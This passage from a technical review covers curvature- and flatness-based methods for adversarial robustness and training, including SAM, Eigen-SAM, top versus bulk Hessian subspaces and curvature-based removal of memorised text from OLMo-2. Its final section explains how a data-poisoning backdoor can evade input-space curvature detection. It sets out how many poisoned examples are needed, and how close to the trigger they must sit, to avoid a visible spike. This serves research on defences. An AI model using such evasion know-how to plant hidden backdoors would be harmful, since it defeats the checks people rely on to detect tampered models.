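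This tolerance matters more on ImageNet, where each step takes longer. LLR used two steps and trained a ResNet-152 in 7 hours on 128 Google TPUs, while adversarial training used 30 steps and took 36 hours. At 4/255, robust accuracy was 47.0% for LLR and 39.7% for adversarial training, though Qin and colleagues tested only 1,000 images and did not run the strongest attack because it required too much compute. At 16/255, both methods scored about 6%. Later adversarial training on ImageNet used only three steps, so LLR's fivefold speedup is partly due to the 30 steps used in the comparison.

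LLR's results support the idea that curvature in the loss makes networks vulnerable. But LLR searches the whole permitted region around each image and never uses the sparsity of the spectrum, so its results are not evidence for penalising only a few known directions.

### The gradient direction in dataset distillation

GUARD, the method of *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization*, applies CURE's penalty to dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a few synthetic images per class so that new networks can train quickly. GUARD first trains a network on the real images with the penalty, probing along the gradient instead of its signs, and then generates the synthetic images from that network. New networks train on these images without the penalty, so they can gain robustness from the first network only through the images.

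Networks trained on GUARD's distilled images keep some robustness under AutoAttack. On ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, networks trained on 100 synthetic images per class kept 64.84% accuracy, compared with 17.93% when distillation left out the penalty. The attacks were mild, with a limit of 1/255. The 64.84% figure is also too high, because PGD with 100 steps reduced the same kind of network to 57.50%, and AutoAttack, which includes two versions of PGD, should be at least as strong. On all of ImageNet, with 50 images per class, GUARD raised robust accuracy from 0.47% to 7.03% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 46.80% to 39.89%.

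With ten ImageNette images per class, GUARD reached 19.69%. An older distillation method with no robustness penalty reached 33.72%, although it used a different type of network. The choice of distillation method can evidently matter more than the curvature penalty.

GUARD beat a slope penalty, which CURE did not do in the CIFAR-100 experiments described earlier. With 50 images per class, GUARD scored 42.47% under AutoAttack, compared with 35.59% for the best of four slope penalties. With ten images per class, the gap was smaller. The best slope penalty in that setting was the strongest one tried, so a stronger one might have closed the gap.

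The paper reports 0.007 seconds per training step for GUARD and 2.198 seconds for adversarial training built into distillation. This roughly 300-fold difference is too large to come from skipping a few PGD steps. The slower method also solves another optimisation problem inside the distillation, so the ratio does not measure how much time a curvature penalty saves over ordinary adversarial training.

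### Flattening every direction through the activation function

A designer can also lower curvature without choosing a direction or adding a penalty. Take a two-layer network with first-layer weights W, output weights a and a smooth activation function σ. The Hessian of its output with respect to the input is

Wᵀ diag(σ″(Wx) ⊙ a) W

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For given weights, an activation with a smaller second derivative σ″ reduces the limit on curvature in every direction at once, at almost no cost.

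*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports that smooth activations with low curvature reduced overfitting in adversarially trained networks but did not raise their peak robustness. Leaky ReLU, which is not smooth but has a gentler kink than ReLU, can also reduce overfitting, so smoothness is not essential.

When training stopped at the best checkpoint, ordinary ReLU reached 51.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.41% for SiLU, the smooth activation with the lowest curvature. On CIFAR-100 they were almost level, at 25.91% and 25.82%. The low-curvature layers that Srinivas and colleagues designed in 2022 were similarly disappointing on their own. Both approaches change curvature everywhere, so a badly chosen direction is unlikely to explain their weak effect.

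### Penalising the slope alone

The penalty that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used on ImageNet is simpler than any of the curvature methods:

0.8 ℓ(x) + 1.2 (ε/s) ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

where s = 0.225 is the constant that rescales the pixel values. For a linear loss, ε‖∇ℓ‖₁ is exactly the largest increase that an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can cause. The slope-only version of SOAR penalised the same quantity and reached just 27.56% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, as described earlier, it came much closer to adversarial training.

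Much of the difference arises because the penalty needs smooth activations. Replacing ReLU with the smooth GeLU in the ResNet-50 raised robust accuracy from 6.82% to 30.00% with the penalty, but by only one percentage point with adversarial training. Smooth activations evidently help more by making the penalty effective than by adding robustness on their own.

Confidence may matter too, because in the logistic example the slope at an image vanishes as confidence grows, just as the curvature does. The ImageNet training recipe included label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the right class slightly below 1, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Both discourage extreme confidence and could have kept the penalty from fading. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not test this, and repeating SOAR with label smoothing and mixup would be worthwhile.

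The slope penalty took 1.85 seconds per batch, against 2.94 for three-step adversarial training and 0.75 for ordinary training. Its disadvantage in robust accuracy grew with the size of the attack:

| ℓ∞ limit | Slope penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 72.04% | 72.46% |
| 2/255 | 66.20% | 67.38% |
| 4/255 | 51.58% | 56.12% |

This again fits the idea that curvature matters more over longer distances. Part of the pattern could also come from the adversarial training, which prepared the network for attacks of 4/255 rather than smaller ones. A stronger slope penalty narrowed the gap at 4/255 to 3.6 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 points.

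In another experiment, the same group trained a Swin transformer so that the gradients of its logits concentrated on the edges of objects in the image, without directly controlling slope or curvature. Robust accuracy rose from zero to 35.02%, and ordinary accuracy was 76.80%. This training may lower the slope indirectly, but it shows that a useful penalty need not be based on the Hessian.

### Adversarial training moved further ahead

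By 2024, the most robust ImageNet classifier that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues listed was a larger, adversarially trained Swin transformer, with 59.56% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the leading entries on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, had passed 70% at 8/255, about 18 points above LLR. They also used adversarial training, with very large networks and millions of artificially generated images. LLR had briefly led on CIFAR-10 in 2019 with a better penalty, but the later gains came mostly from more data and computation, which curvature penalties were meant to avoid.

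## Flattening the loss in weight space: sharpness-aware training

The penalties described so far flatten the loss around each image. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues published in 2021, flattens it around the weights. It was designed to improve accuracy on unseen data, but researchers have since tested whether it also makes models more robust to attacks and protects the safety training of language models. Like CURE, SAM uses the gradient as a substitute for the top eigenvector.

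### A step uphill before each step down

SAM looks for weights θ at which the loss stays low even after the worst change of length ρ:

minimise over θ: max L(θ + ρv), over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Searching for the worst v at every update would take too long, so SAM tries only the gradient direction:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
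3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Go back to θ and take an ordinary training step with the gradient from the uphill point.

With learning rate η, the update is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ρg/‖g‖)

It needs two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary update.

Under the quadratic approximation, the gradient at the uphill point is g + ρHg/‖g‖. SAM therefore multiplies the part of the gradient along each eigenvector by 1 + ρλ/‖g‖, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The earlier two-variable valley has eigenvalues 9 and 1. If the gradient has length 1 and ρ = 0.1, the factors are 1.9 across the valley and 1.1 along its floor.

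This moves the weights faster down the steep walls, but it cannot make the walls less steep, because a quadratic loss has the same Hessian everywhere. The eigenvalues can fall only if curvature varies from place to place, which requires the next term of the expansion. Luo, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, include that term and find that SAM approximately minimises

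L + ρ‖g‖ + (ρ²/2) · gᵀHg/‖g‖²

averaged over batches, with the direction of g held fixed in the last term. The middle term penalises slope. The last penalises curvature along the gradient, so SAM targets the top eigenvalue only if the gradient points along the top eigenvector.

### The largest eigenvalue or the trace

Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, analysed networks with a connected set of weights that all minimise the loss, and asked which of these weights each method favours when ρ is very small.

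| Method | What it lowers |
|---|---|
| Exact search for the worst direction | Largest eigenvalue |
| Exact minimisation of the loss one gradient step uphill | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue |
| Averaging over random directions | Trace |
| SAM, using the whole dataset for each update | Largest eigenvalue |
| SAM, using one example for each update | Trace |
| SAM, using ordinary batches | Unknown |

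SAM roughly approximates the method in the second row, but it lowers a different eigenvalue. It ignores how the uphill direction changes as the weights change, and this omission happens to help.

When SAM uses the whole dataset at each step, the gradient lines up with the top eigenvector of the Hessian. On a quadratic loss, the uphill step makes the weights overshoot the bottom of the valley. In the two-variable example with η = ρ = 0.1, the weights eventually jump between the steep walls, about 0.08 from the bottom on each side, while their movement along the floor dies out, so the gradient points along the top eigenvector. Wen and colleagues proved that something similar happens for more general losses late in training.

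When each update uses one example, the gradient aligns automatically with the top eigenvector of that example's Hessian near any point where a single-output network fits the example exactly. At such a point the Hessian has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so nearby gradients must lie almost along its eigenvector. The average of these eigenvalues over all examples is the trace of the full Hessian. The proof requires a loss that reaches its minimum at a finite output, such as squared error, so it does not cover cross-entropy.

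Neither argument covers ordinary batches. If two batches have different top eigenvectors, the gradients cannot always align with both. Wen and colleagues report that SAM's test accuracy improves as batches get smaller, and smaller batches bring SAM closer to the case where it lowers the Hessian's trace. The bulk of the spectrum can account for much of the trace, so SAM's success is weak evidence for targeting a few sharp directions.

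Agarwala and Dauphin (2023) showed in *SAM operates far from home* that SAM also limits large eigenvalues long before training reaches a minimum. The quadratic example suggests why. An ordinary update multiplies the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, so the weights overshoot further each time once λ exceeds 2/η, which is 20 for η = 0.1. With SAM's extra factor, again for a gradient of length 1 and ρ = 0.1, this threshold falls to 10, so training cannot settle in some valleys where ordinary updates could.

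### Adding the top eigenvector to the step

In practice the gradient may be a poor substitute for the top eigenvector. Luo and colleagues trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 with SAM and found that the two were poorly aligned and that SAM did not lower the top eigenvalue efficiently. Their alignment score is strict, since a cosine similarity of 0.5 counts as zero.

Eigen-SAM, a variant of sharpness-aware training, estimates the Hessian's top eigenvector every 100 updates with five rounds of power iteration. It then adjusts every uphill step by adding a multiple of the eigenvector's component perpendicular to the gradient. This raises the computation from 2 times that of ordinary training to between 2.05 and 2.10 times. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images.

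| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | SAM | Eigen-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74.6% | 77.4% | 78.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 79.8% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 88.6% | 89.5% | 89.8% |

The comparison in the first three rows favours SAM and Eigen-SAM, because all methods made 200 passes through the data and ordinary training used half as much computation per pass. In the last row, ordinary training made twice as many updates, and the gains from SAM and Eigen-SAM were smaller than in the other two CIFAR-100 rows.

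Eigen-SAM improved accuracy over SAM by up to 0.9 percentage points, with at most 5% more computation. It kept most of the gain when the eigenvector was estimated only every 1,000 updates. This is good evidence that targeting a single sharp direction in weight space can be worthwhile, at least for ordinary accuracy. It is less clear that a lower top eigenvalue caused the gain, because Eigen-SAM also ended with a smaller Hessian trace than SAM on CIFAR-100.

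The slope of the loss also matters in SAM, as it did in CURE. When Luo and colleagues reversed SAM's first step so that it moved downhill, a ResNet-18 reached 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than with ordinary training. Reversing the step leaves the curvature term unchanged but rewards steep slopes instead of penalising them. A slope penalty alone gave 95.0%, less than SAM's 95.5%.

### How a change of input resembles a change of weights

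Low weight-space curvature might protect against altered images because, for a single image, changing the input can have the same effect as changing the first layer. If that layer multiplies the image x by a matrix W, then

W(x + δ) = (W + ΔW)x, with ΔW = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖²

The size of ΔW is ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 28, and changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.7, so ΔW is at most about 6% of the size of W. If no change of up to 6% to the first layer's weights raises the loss on this image much, then no such perturbation can either.

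Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, extend this to all the weights. For small changes, every input perturbation of length γ has a matching weight change no longer than γ times a ratio. This ratio is the most that the network amplifies an input change divided by the least that it amplifies a weight change. A network that is very sensitive to its input therefore needs a much larger flat region in weight space to be safe.

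But the matching weight change is different for every image, while the weight-space Hessian describes the average loss. If a weight change raises the loss by 10 on one of 50,000 training images and leaves the others unaffected, the average rises by only 0.0002. In principle, the average loss could be flat along all such directions while every image had an adversarial example nearby.

*Adversarial weight perturbation* (AWP) avoids some of this problem by flattening the adversarial loss instead of the ordinary one. For each batch, it finds adversarial images with PGD, moves the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss on those images, and computes the training gradient there. As in SAM, it then applies the update to the original weights.

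The case for AWP rests on the finding in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* that, in adversarially trained networks, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images grew as the adversarial loss became sharper around the weights. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached its highest robust test accuracy after 103 epochs. Until then, the loss was flat and the gap was small. Afterwards both increased, and by epoch 200 robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images. Networks trained with other methods also had larger gaps when the loss was sharper.

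A small gap between robust accuracy on training and test images does not guarantee high robustness. Stopping early gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap of the methods compared, but not the highest robust accuracy on test images, because the network had reached only about 60% on the training images. The paper reports that AWP consistently improved several forms of adversarial training. Weight flatness evidently helps the robustness learned on training images carry over to new ones.

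There is less evidence that flatness creates robustness without adversarial training. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which sharpness-aware training alone made networks more robust. But Xu and Zhang's adversarially trained networks had much higher top weight-space eigenvalues than ordinary ones, so a network can be robust without having a flat loss in weight space.

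### The same network with sharp or flat weights

Dinh and colleagues (2017) raised the more basic objection that weights that compute the same function can lie in sharp or flat regions of the loss. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged but changes the weight-space Hessian.

Suppose a network with two positive weights, a and b, maps x to a · ReLU(bx) and has the loss ½(output − 1)² at x = 1. Whenever ab = 1, the loss is zero and the weight-space Hessian has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²), so its eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0.

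| First weight b | Second weight a | Output at x = 1 | Largest weight-space eigenvalue | Input-space curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | about 100 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | about 10,000 | 1 |

Moving from the last row to the first lowers the top weight-space eigenvalue by a factor of 5,000 without changing the network's output for any input, so its adversarial examples stay the same. A training method that penalises this eigenvalue could therefore reduce it greatly just by balancing the layers, without making the network more robust. For the same reason, no fixed limit on the eigenvalue can separate robust networks from fragile ones.

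One reply is to measure changes relative to the size of the weights. AWP limits the size of the change in each layer to a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights, and *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) measures flatness in a similar way. In the example, raising both weights by 10% gives an output of 1.21 and a loss of 0.022 in every row.

Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead multiplies curvature by the squared size of the weights. For the first weight, this gives b² · a² = 1 in every row. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti derived an exact version for convolutional networks that average their features over the image before the final layer (*An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, 2026). They report a strong correlation between flatness on this measure and performance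 on unseen data.

Another way to avoid the objection is to measure curvature in input space, which depends only on the function the network computes. In *The Curvature Rate λ*, Poschl (2025) uses the growth rate of successive derivatives with respect to the input. In small networks trained on clean data from a two-dimensional toy problem, this measure had no significant correlation with test error. On MNIST with deliberately wrong labels, the flattest networks had the highest error. So removing the dependence on scale does not by itself make flatness a sign of a better network.

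### Flat regions where the network is wrong

Walter and colleagues tried to turn relative flatness into a guarantee against adversarial examples. They apply the earlier argument to the last layer, where a change in the image acts through the features h that enter it. If W now stands for the last layer's weights and pⱼ for the probability of class j, their measure of sharpness is

κ = ‖W‖² ‖h‖² Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

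One upper bound on how much a weight perturbation of length δ can raise the loss has a term proportional to κδ², where κ is the sharpness, and another proportional to δ³. Lower sharpness increases the distance the weights can move while the rise in loss is guaranteed to stay within a given limit, but the cubic term keeps that distance finite even when κ is zero.

Higher confidence can lower κ without improving robustness, the same problem that made the first versions of SOAR fail. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant above 1 raises ‖W‖², but once the network is confident, the sum shrinks faster than ‖W‖² grows, so κ falls even though the decision boundary does not move.

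Walter and colleagues used this rescaling to control sharpness in a trained ResNet-18, multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. Under a weak attack, the loss of the flattened networks stayed almost constant for many steps and then rose sharply. The rescaling had made the loss flatter near the image and steeper further away.

They also measured κ during a stronger attack, with ten PGD steps and a limit of 8/255. Sharpness rose to a peak near the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The formula explains why. With two classes, the sum is 0.02 when the right class has a probability of 99%, 0.5 at 50%, and 0.02 at 1%. A confidently wrong network therefore looks as flat as a confidently right one. Walter and colleagues call these flat, wrong regions the "Uncanny Valley", which is also the title of their 2024 paper on relative flatness.

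*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) found an error in the guarantee itself. Walter and colleagues drop the slope term on the grounds that training has reached a minimum, but at a minimum of the average loss, the slopes of individual examples can cancel without being zero. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples at x = 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of two-thirds. Moving one of the label-1 examples to x = 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, over 210 times the 0.000011 that the formula allows.

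The missing slope also matters in trained networks. Opazo perturbed the last-layer features of 2,048 test images in each of five CIFAR-10 ResNets. In every case, changes of up to 0.3% of the features' length raised the loss by more than the curvature term could account for. When Opazo used curvature alone to calculate how far the features could move before the loss rose by 0.1, the result overestimated the distance in 24% of cases.

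κ also partly depends on how the weights represent a function. Adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can make κ arbitrarily large. In Opazo's ResNets, which stored the weights in the ordinary way, removing the part shared by all classes lowered κ by only about 10% at first and by less as training went on. But fixing one class's weights at zero, a standard convention in statistics, doubles κ on average compared with removing the shared part.

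Opazo's corrected bound solves both problems. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes, then a feature change d raises the loss by at most

‖g‖ ‖d‖ + (D²/8) ‖d‖²

This bound has the same form as the inequality behind Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' theorem, but it uses D²/4, which limits curvature everywhere, instead of the largest eigenvalue at one point. The bound was typically only 4% above the actual rise in loss for very small feature changes, but 38 times too high for changes of 1% of the features' length. Applying it to images also requires a proven limit on how much the earlier layers amplify input changes, which ordinary training does not provide.

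## What the low-curvature directions do

In weight space, experiments on training and memorisation indicate that a defence cannot safely flatten only the top eigendirections and ignore the bulk. In input space, a theory of data poisoning describes effective backdoors that produce almost no sharp direction for a defence to find.

### Most of the gradient, little of the progress

Early evidence suggested that learning happened in the top directions. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, studied the top subspace of the weight-space Hessian, which is spanned by its top k eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes. They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, and a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In each case, the share of the gradient's squared length inside the top subspace started small and rose close to 1 early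 in training.

From about the 100th training step onward, the space spanned by the top ten eigenvectors changed little, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within it. The space spanned by the next ten changed much faster. A defence could therefore reuse its estimate of the top subspace for many updates, but probably not if it targeted more directions than there are classes.

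A small step against the gradient g with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η‖g‖². If 95% of ‖g‖² lies in the top subspace, a step confined to that subspace should achieve about 95% of the reduction. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that learning might happen mostly in the top subspace.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained small networks on 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, and a small transformer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. They began with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each update uses a small random batch of examples. Once the part of the gradient in the top subspace was at least 95% as long as the whole gradient, they switched to one of two variants. Dom-SGD keeps only the part of each update that lies in the top subspace, and Bulk-SGD keeps the rest.

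Under Dom-SGD the training loss stopped falling and eventually rose slowly. Bulk-SGD lowered the loss as effectively as ordinary SGD, even though it threw away most of every update. At the switch, training accuracy was about 53% for the CIFAR-10 network and 69% for the transformer, so both still had plenty to learn. Confining updates to the top subspace also failed with SAM, with momentum, and with Adam, which is the usual training method for language models. *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape* (2022) had already found that single steps in the bulk consistently lowered the loss.

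### Noise across a narrow valley

Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss that has one steep direction and one flat one:

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

This loss is the average of two examples' losses, L + 100xy and L − 100xy. Training on both at once quickly brings x close to zero and then moves slowly along y. SGD uses one example at a time, and because the two examples' gradients push x in opposite directions, each update moves the weights off the valley floor.

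At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so it points almost exactly along x, the steep direction. But x accounts for only 0.05 of the loss, and y for the other 0.125. Updating x alone can even raise the average loss. With a learning rate of 0.0001, x moves to 0.004 or 0.014 depending on the example drawn, and the average loss due to x rises from 0.050 to 0.053. Updating y alone lowers the average loss slightly.

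In *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for quadratic losses in many dimensions. If the top eigenvalues are far enough above the bulk, then for a range of step sizes, updates in the top subspace raise the expected loss while updates in the bulk subspace lower it.

Real networks behaved as the valley picture predicts. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to gradients computed on the full dataset, the gradient's alignment with the top subspace disappeared almost at once, and it returned when they switched back. At large learning rates, full-dataset training also produced the alignment, because the weights bounced between the valley walls even without batch noise.

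These findings about weights imply that blocking weight changes along the top eigendirections would not stop someone from training a network further, since most of the progress happens in other directions. But they don't cover curvature penalties, which change the training objective instead of removing part of each update.

### Stability from the top, speed from the bulk

The top directions still matter for stable training. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, scaled the top and bulk parts of each update separately while training a small transformer. Enlarging the top part caused sudden spikes in the loss but hardly changed the overall speed of training. Tripling the bulk part made training much faster, but tripling both parts made it diverge.

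Existing training methods may already exploit this difference. Song and colleagues calculated an effective learning rate for each subspace, which measures how far the weights move relative to the gradient there. The table shows averages over the first 1,000 steps for the transformer, trained with the full dataset at each update.

| Method | Effective rate, top subspace | Effective rate, bulk |
|---|---|---|
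| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Methods with a higher rate in the bulk trained faster. The rate in the top subspace was a poor guide to speed.

Zhou and colleagues' method, BSFA, halves the part of each update that lies along the top eigenvectors of the Hessian and multiplies the rest by four. A ResNet-18 trained with BSFA on CIFAR-10 needed 50 passes through the data to reach the accuracy that normally took 200. These counts exclude the time spent finding the top eigenvectors with the Lanczos algorithm every ten steps, which Zhou and colleagues consider prohibitive for large models.

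Zhou and colleagues' faster version looks for the directions in which recent updates varied most. Updates swing back and forth across steep valleys, so these directions approximate the top eigenvectors, and finding them requires no Hessian-vector products. The faster version roughly halved the training needed for language models with 72 million and 134 million weights. A defence that has to track sharp weight directions could use the same approximation, although Zhou and colleagues did not try it for that purpose.

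Removing the top part altogether is riskier. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, Zakarin and Singh (2025) used Bulk-SGD from the first step on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a learning rate of 0.01, a fully connected network reached about 39% test accuracy with the top ten directions removed, compared with 39.7% for ordinary SGD. At a learning rate of 0.1, it reached between 20% and 33% with the top 20 removed, compared with 40.8% for ordinary SGD.

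The failures came from rising curvature. Under ordinary SGD the top eigenvalues grew and then levelled off, but under Bulk-SGD they kept growing, as did the smaller ones. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* proposes that when noise makes the weights fluctuate along the top directions, the average gradient gains an extra term that lowers sharpness. Adding this term to full-dataset training made sharpness change more as it does under SGD. Preventing a network from moving along its sharp directions can therefore make it sharper, which is the opposite of what a flattening defence is meant to do.

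Zakarin and Singh also varied the two parts separately. Emphasising the bulk gave the lowest training losses, but test accuracy was highest when the top part was relatively large. This fits Eigen-SAM's gains in test accuracy. The top directions can be worth targeting even if they do little to lower the training loss.

### Not every flat direction matters

In these experiments, the bulk is every direction outside the top few, and much of it may do nothing. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, computed how small changes to a network's starting weights affected its weights after training. The network had 4,810 weights and classified handwritten digits. Training left changes along about 3,000 directions almost unaltered.

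Belrose and Scherlis also use the term "bulk", but only for these untouched directions. Training confined to them failed unless it included about 4,000 directions, and training without them worked as well as ordinary training. These results are compatible with those of Song and colleagues, because their bulk would also include the roughly 1,800 directions along which this small network does learn. Useful learning seems to happen in a group of directions much larger than the number of classes but smaller than the whole weight space.

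Belrose and Scherlis found that changes along the untouched directions had virtually no effect on predictions for test digits. On white noise or digits with inverted colours, these changes affected predictions about as much as changes along other directions. A direction that looks flat on ordinary data can therefore affect how a network responds to unusual inputs. They did not test adversarial examples or backdoor triggers, so it is unknown whether this extends to attacks.

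### Memorised text in flat weight directions

Memorisation is a clearer example of why directions in the bulk can matter. If a network has memorised a single example, a small change to certain weights can sharply raise the loss on it. Averaging over the dataset can hide this sensitivity, just as it can hide a single image's adversarial examples. If a direction has curvature 1,000 on one example in 10,000 and zero on the rest, its average curvature is 0.1, a tenth that of a direction with curvature 1 on every example.

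Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this to remove memorised material from language models. They estimated curvature with K-FAC, an approximation to the Fisher information matrix that treats each weight matrix W separately. For each W, K-FAC averages the outer products of the layer's inputs to get a matrix A, and the outer products of the gradients at its output to get a matrix G. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, then uvᵀ is a direction in weight space with estimated curvature λμ.

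The edit splits W into components along these directions. It keeps just enough of the highest-curvature components to reach a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, Merullo and colleagues edited two matrices in each of three layers and kept 60% of the curvature. The table shows the effect on recitation and several standard tests.

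| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Reciting memorised historical quotations exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Trivia questions, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
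| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

Recitation almost disappeared and arithmetic suffered badly, while some kinds of reasoning improved. On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. The edit damaged recall of rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy on naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed. This would be expected if averaging hides directions that few examples use. Merullo and colleagues caution that some flat directions may be used for precise calculation rather than for storing memorised answers.

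The edit also made the model worse at ordinary text, raising its average loss per token by about 0.18. The removed components therefore mattered to the loss, even though their low curvature had made them look unimportant.

Curvature may not be essential to the method. Merullo and colleagues also tried removing the weakest singular directions of the weight matrices, which requires no data. In the same model, this reduced exact recitation to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations, with slightly less damage to ordinary text. But in a model with 1 billion weights, the curvature method did better on quotations, reducing exact recitation to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the singular-direction method. K-FAC also leaves out the coupling between layers, which Granziol and Juarev found to be strong in Qwen-0.6B, so a component with low estimated curvature might have higher curvature in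 the full Hessian.

In an experiment closer to data poisoning, Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet after giving 10% of the training images random labels. The trained network repeated the wrong label for 81.6% of those images. After they removed low-curvature components from two layers, it did so for 3.5% and gave the correct label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on unseen images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

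A defence aimed at the top weight-space directions would have missed most of this damage. Backdoors may behave differently, but the experiment included no triggers. Unlike randomly mislabelled images, which have little in common, backdoored images share a trigger and a target label, so their curvature could add up in the average over examples and produce a sharp direction.

Input-space curvature gives a different view of memorisation because researchers can measure it at each example before averaging. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that image generators start to memorise when the curvature at training images separates from that at validation images. But the curvature at a single image did not show how many copies of it were in the training set.

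### How a poison can hide from input-space curvature

Granziol's theory of data poisoning concerns the input-space Hessian at an image that carries the trigger. It treats a wide network as kernel regression, in which a prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Two inputs a distance r apart have similarity exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where ℓ (not the loss here) is the distance over which the model's outputs vary.

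Suppose an attacker adds m almost identical examples with a target value of 1. Together they receive a weight of m/(c + m), where c depends on how strongly training discourages large weights. At a triggered input a distance r away, they shift the prediction by

Δf = m/(c + m) · exp(−r²/2ℓ²)

Differentiating with respect to the input gives a slope of size (r/ℓ²)Δf. For squared error, the Gauss–Newton term has a single non-zero eigenvalue, equal to the slope squared. If the poison dominates the slope at that input, this gives the formula introduced earlier, now with r and ℓ for the two distances:

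Λ = (r²/ℓ⁴)(Δf)²

Doubling the poison's effect quadruples the spike in curvature. The spike almost vanishes at small r because the input is then near a local maximum of the model's output, where the slope is close to zero. The table shows both effects for ℓ = 1 and c = 10.

| Poisoned examples | Shift at r = 0.5 | Spike at r = 0.5 | Shift at r = 0.05 | Spike at r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.0016 | 0.09 | 0.00002 |
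| 10 | 0.44 | 0.049 | 0.50 | 0.0006 |
| 90 | 0.79 | 0.158 | 0.90 | 0.0020 |

Suppose ordinary images have a top curvature of 0.1. At r = 0.5, ten poisoned examples move the prediction almost halfway to the target without producing a visible spike, while 90 produce one. At r = 0.05, no number of examples would produce a visible spike, because the shift cannot exceed 1 and so the spike cannot exceed 0.0025. Poisoning cannot be hidden this way in a linear model, where the slope is the same everywhere.

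The formula leaves out the network-curvature term, which is not always zero. At the top of the hill, the model's output curves downwards by Δf/ℓ² in every direction, and the loss Hessian multiplies this by the prediction error. With 90 poisoned examples at r = 0.05, a prediction of zero before the poisoning and a true value of zero, this adds a curvature of about −0.81 in every direction, far larger in magnitude than the spike of 0.002. A defender who measured the whole spectrum at a triggered image might notice this, but it would not reveal the trigger, because no direction stands out.

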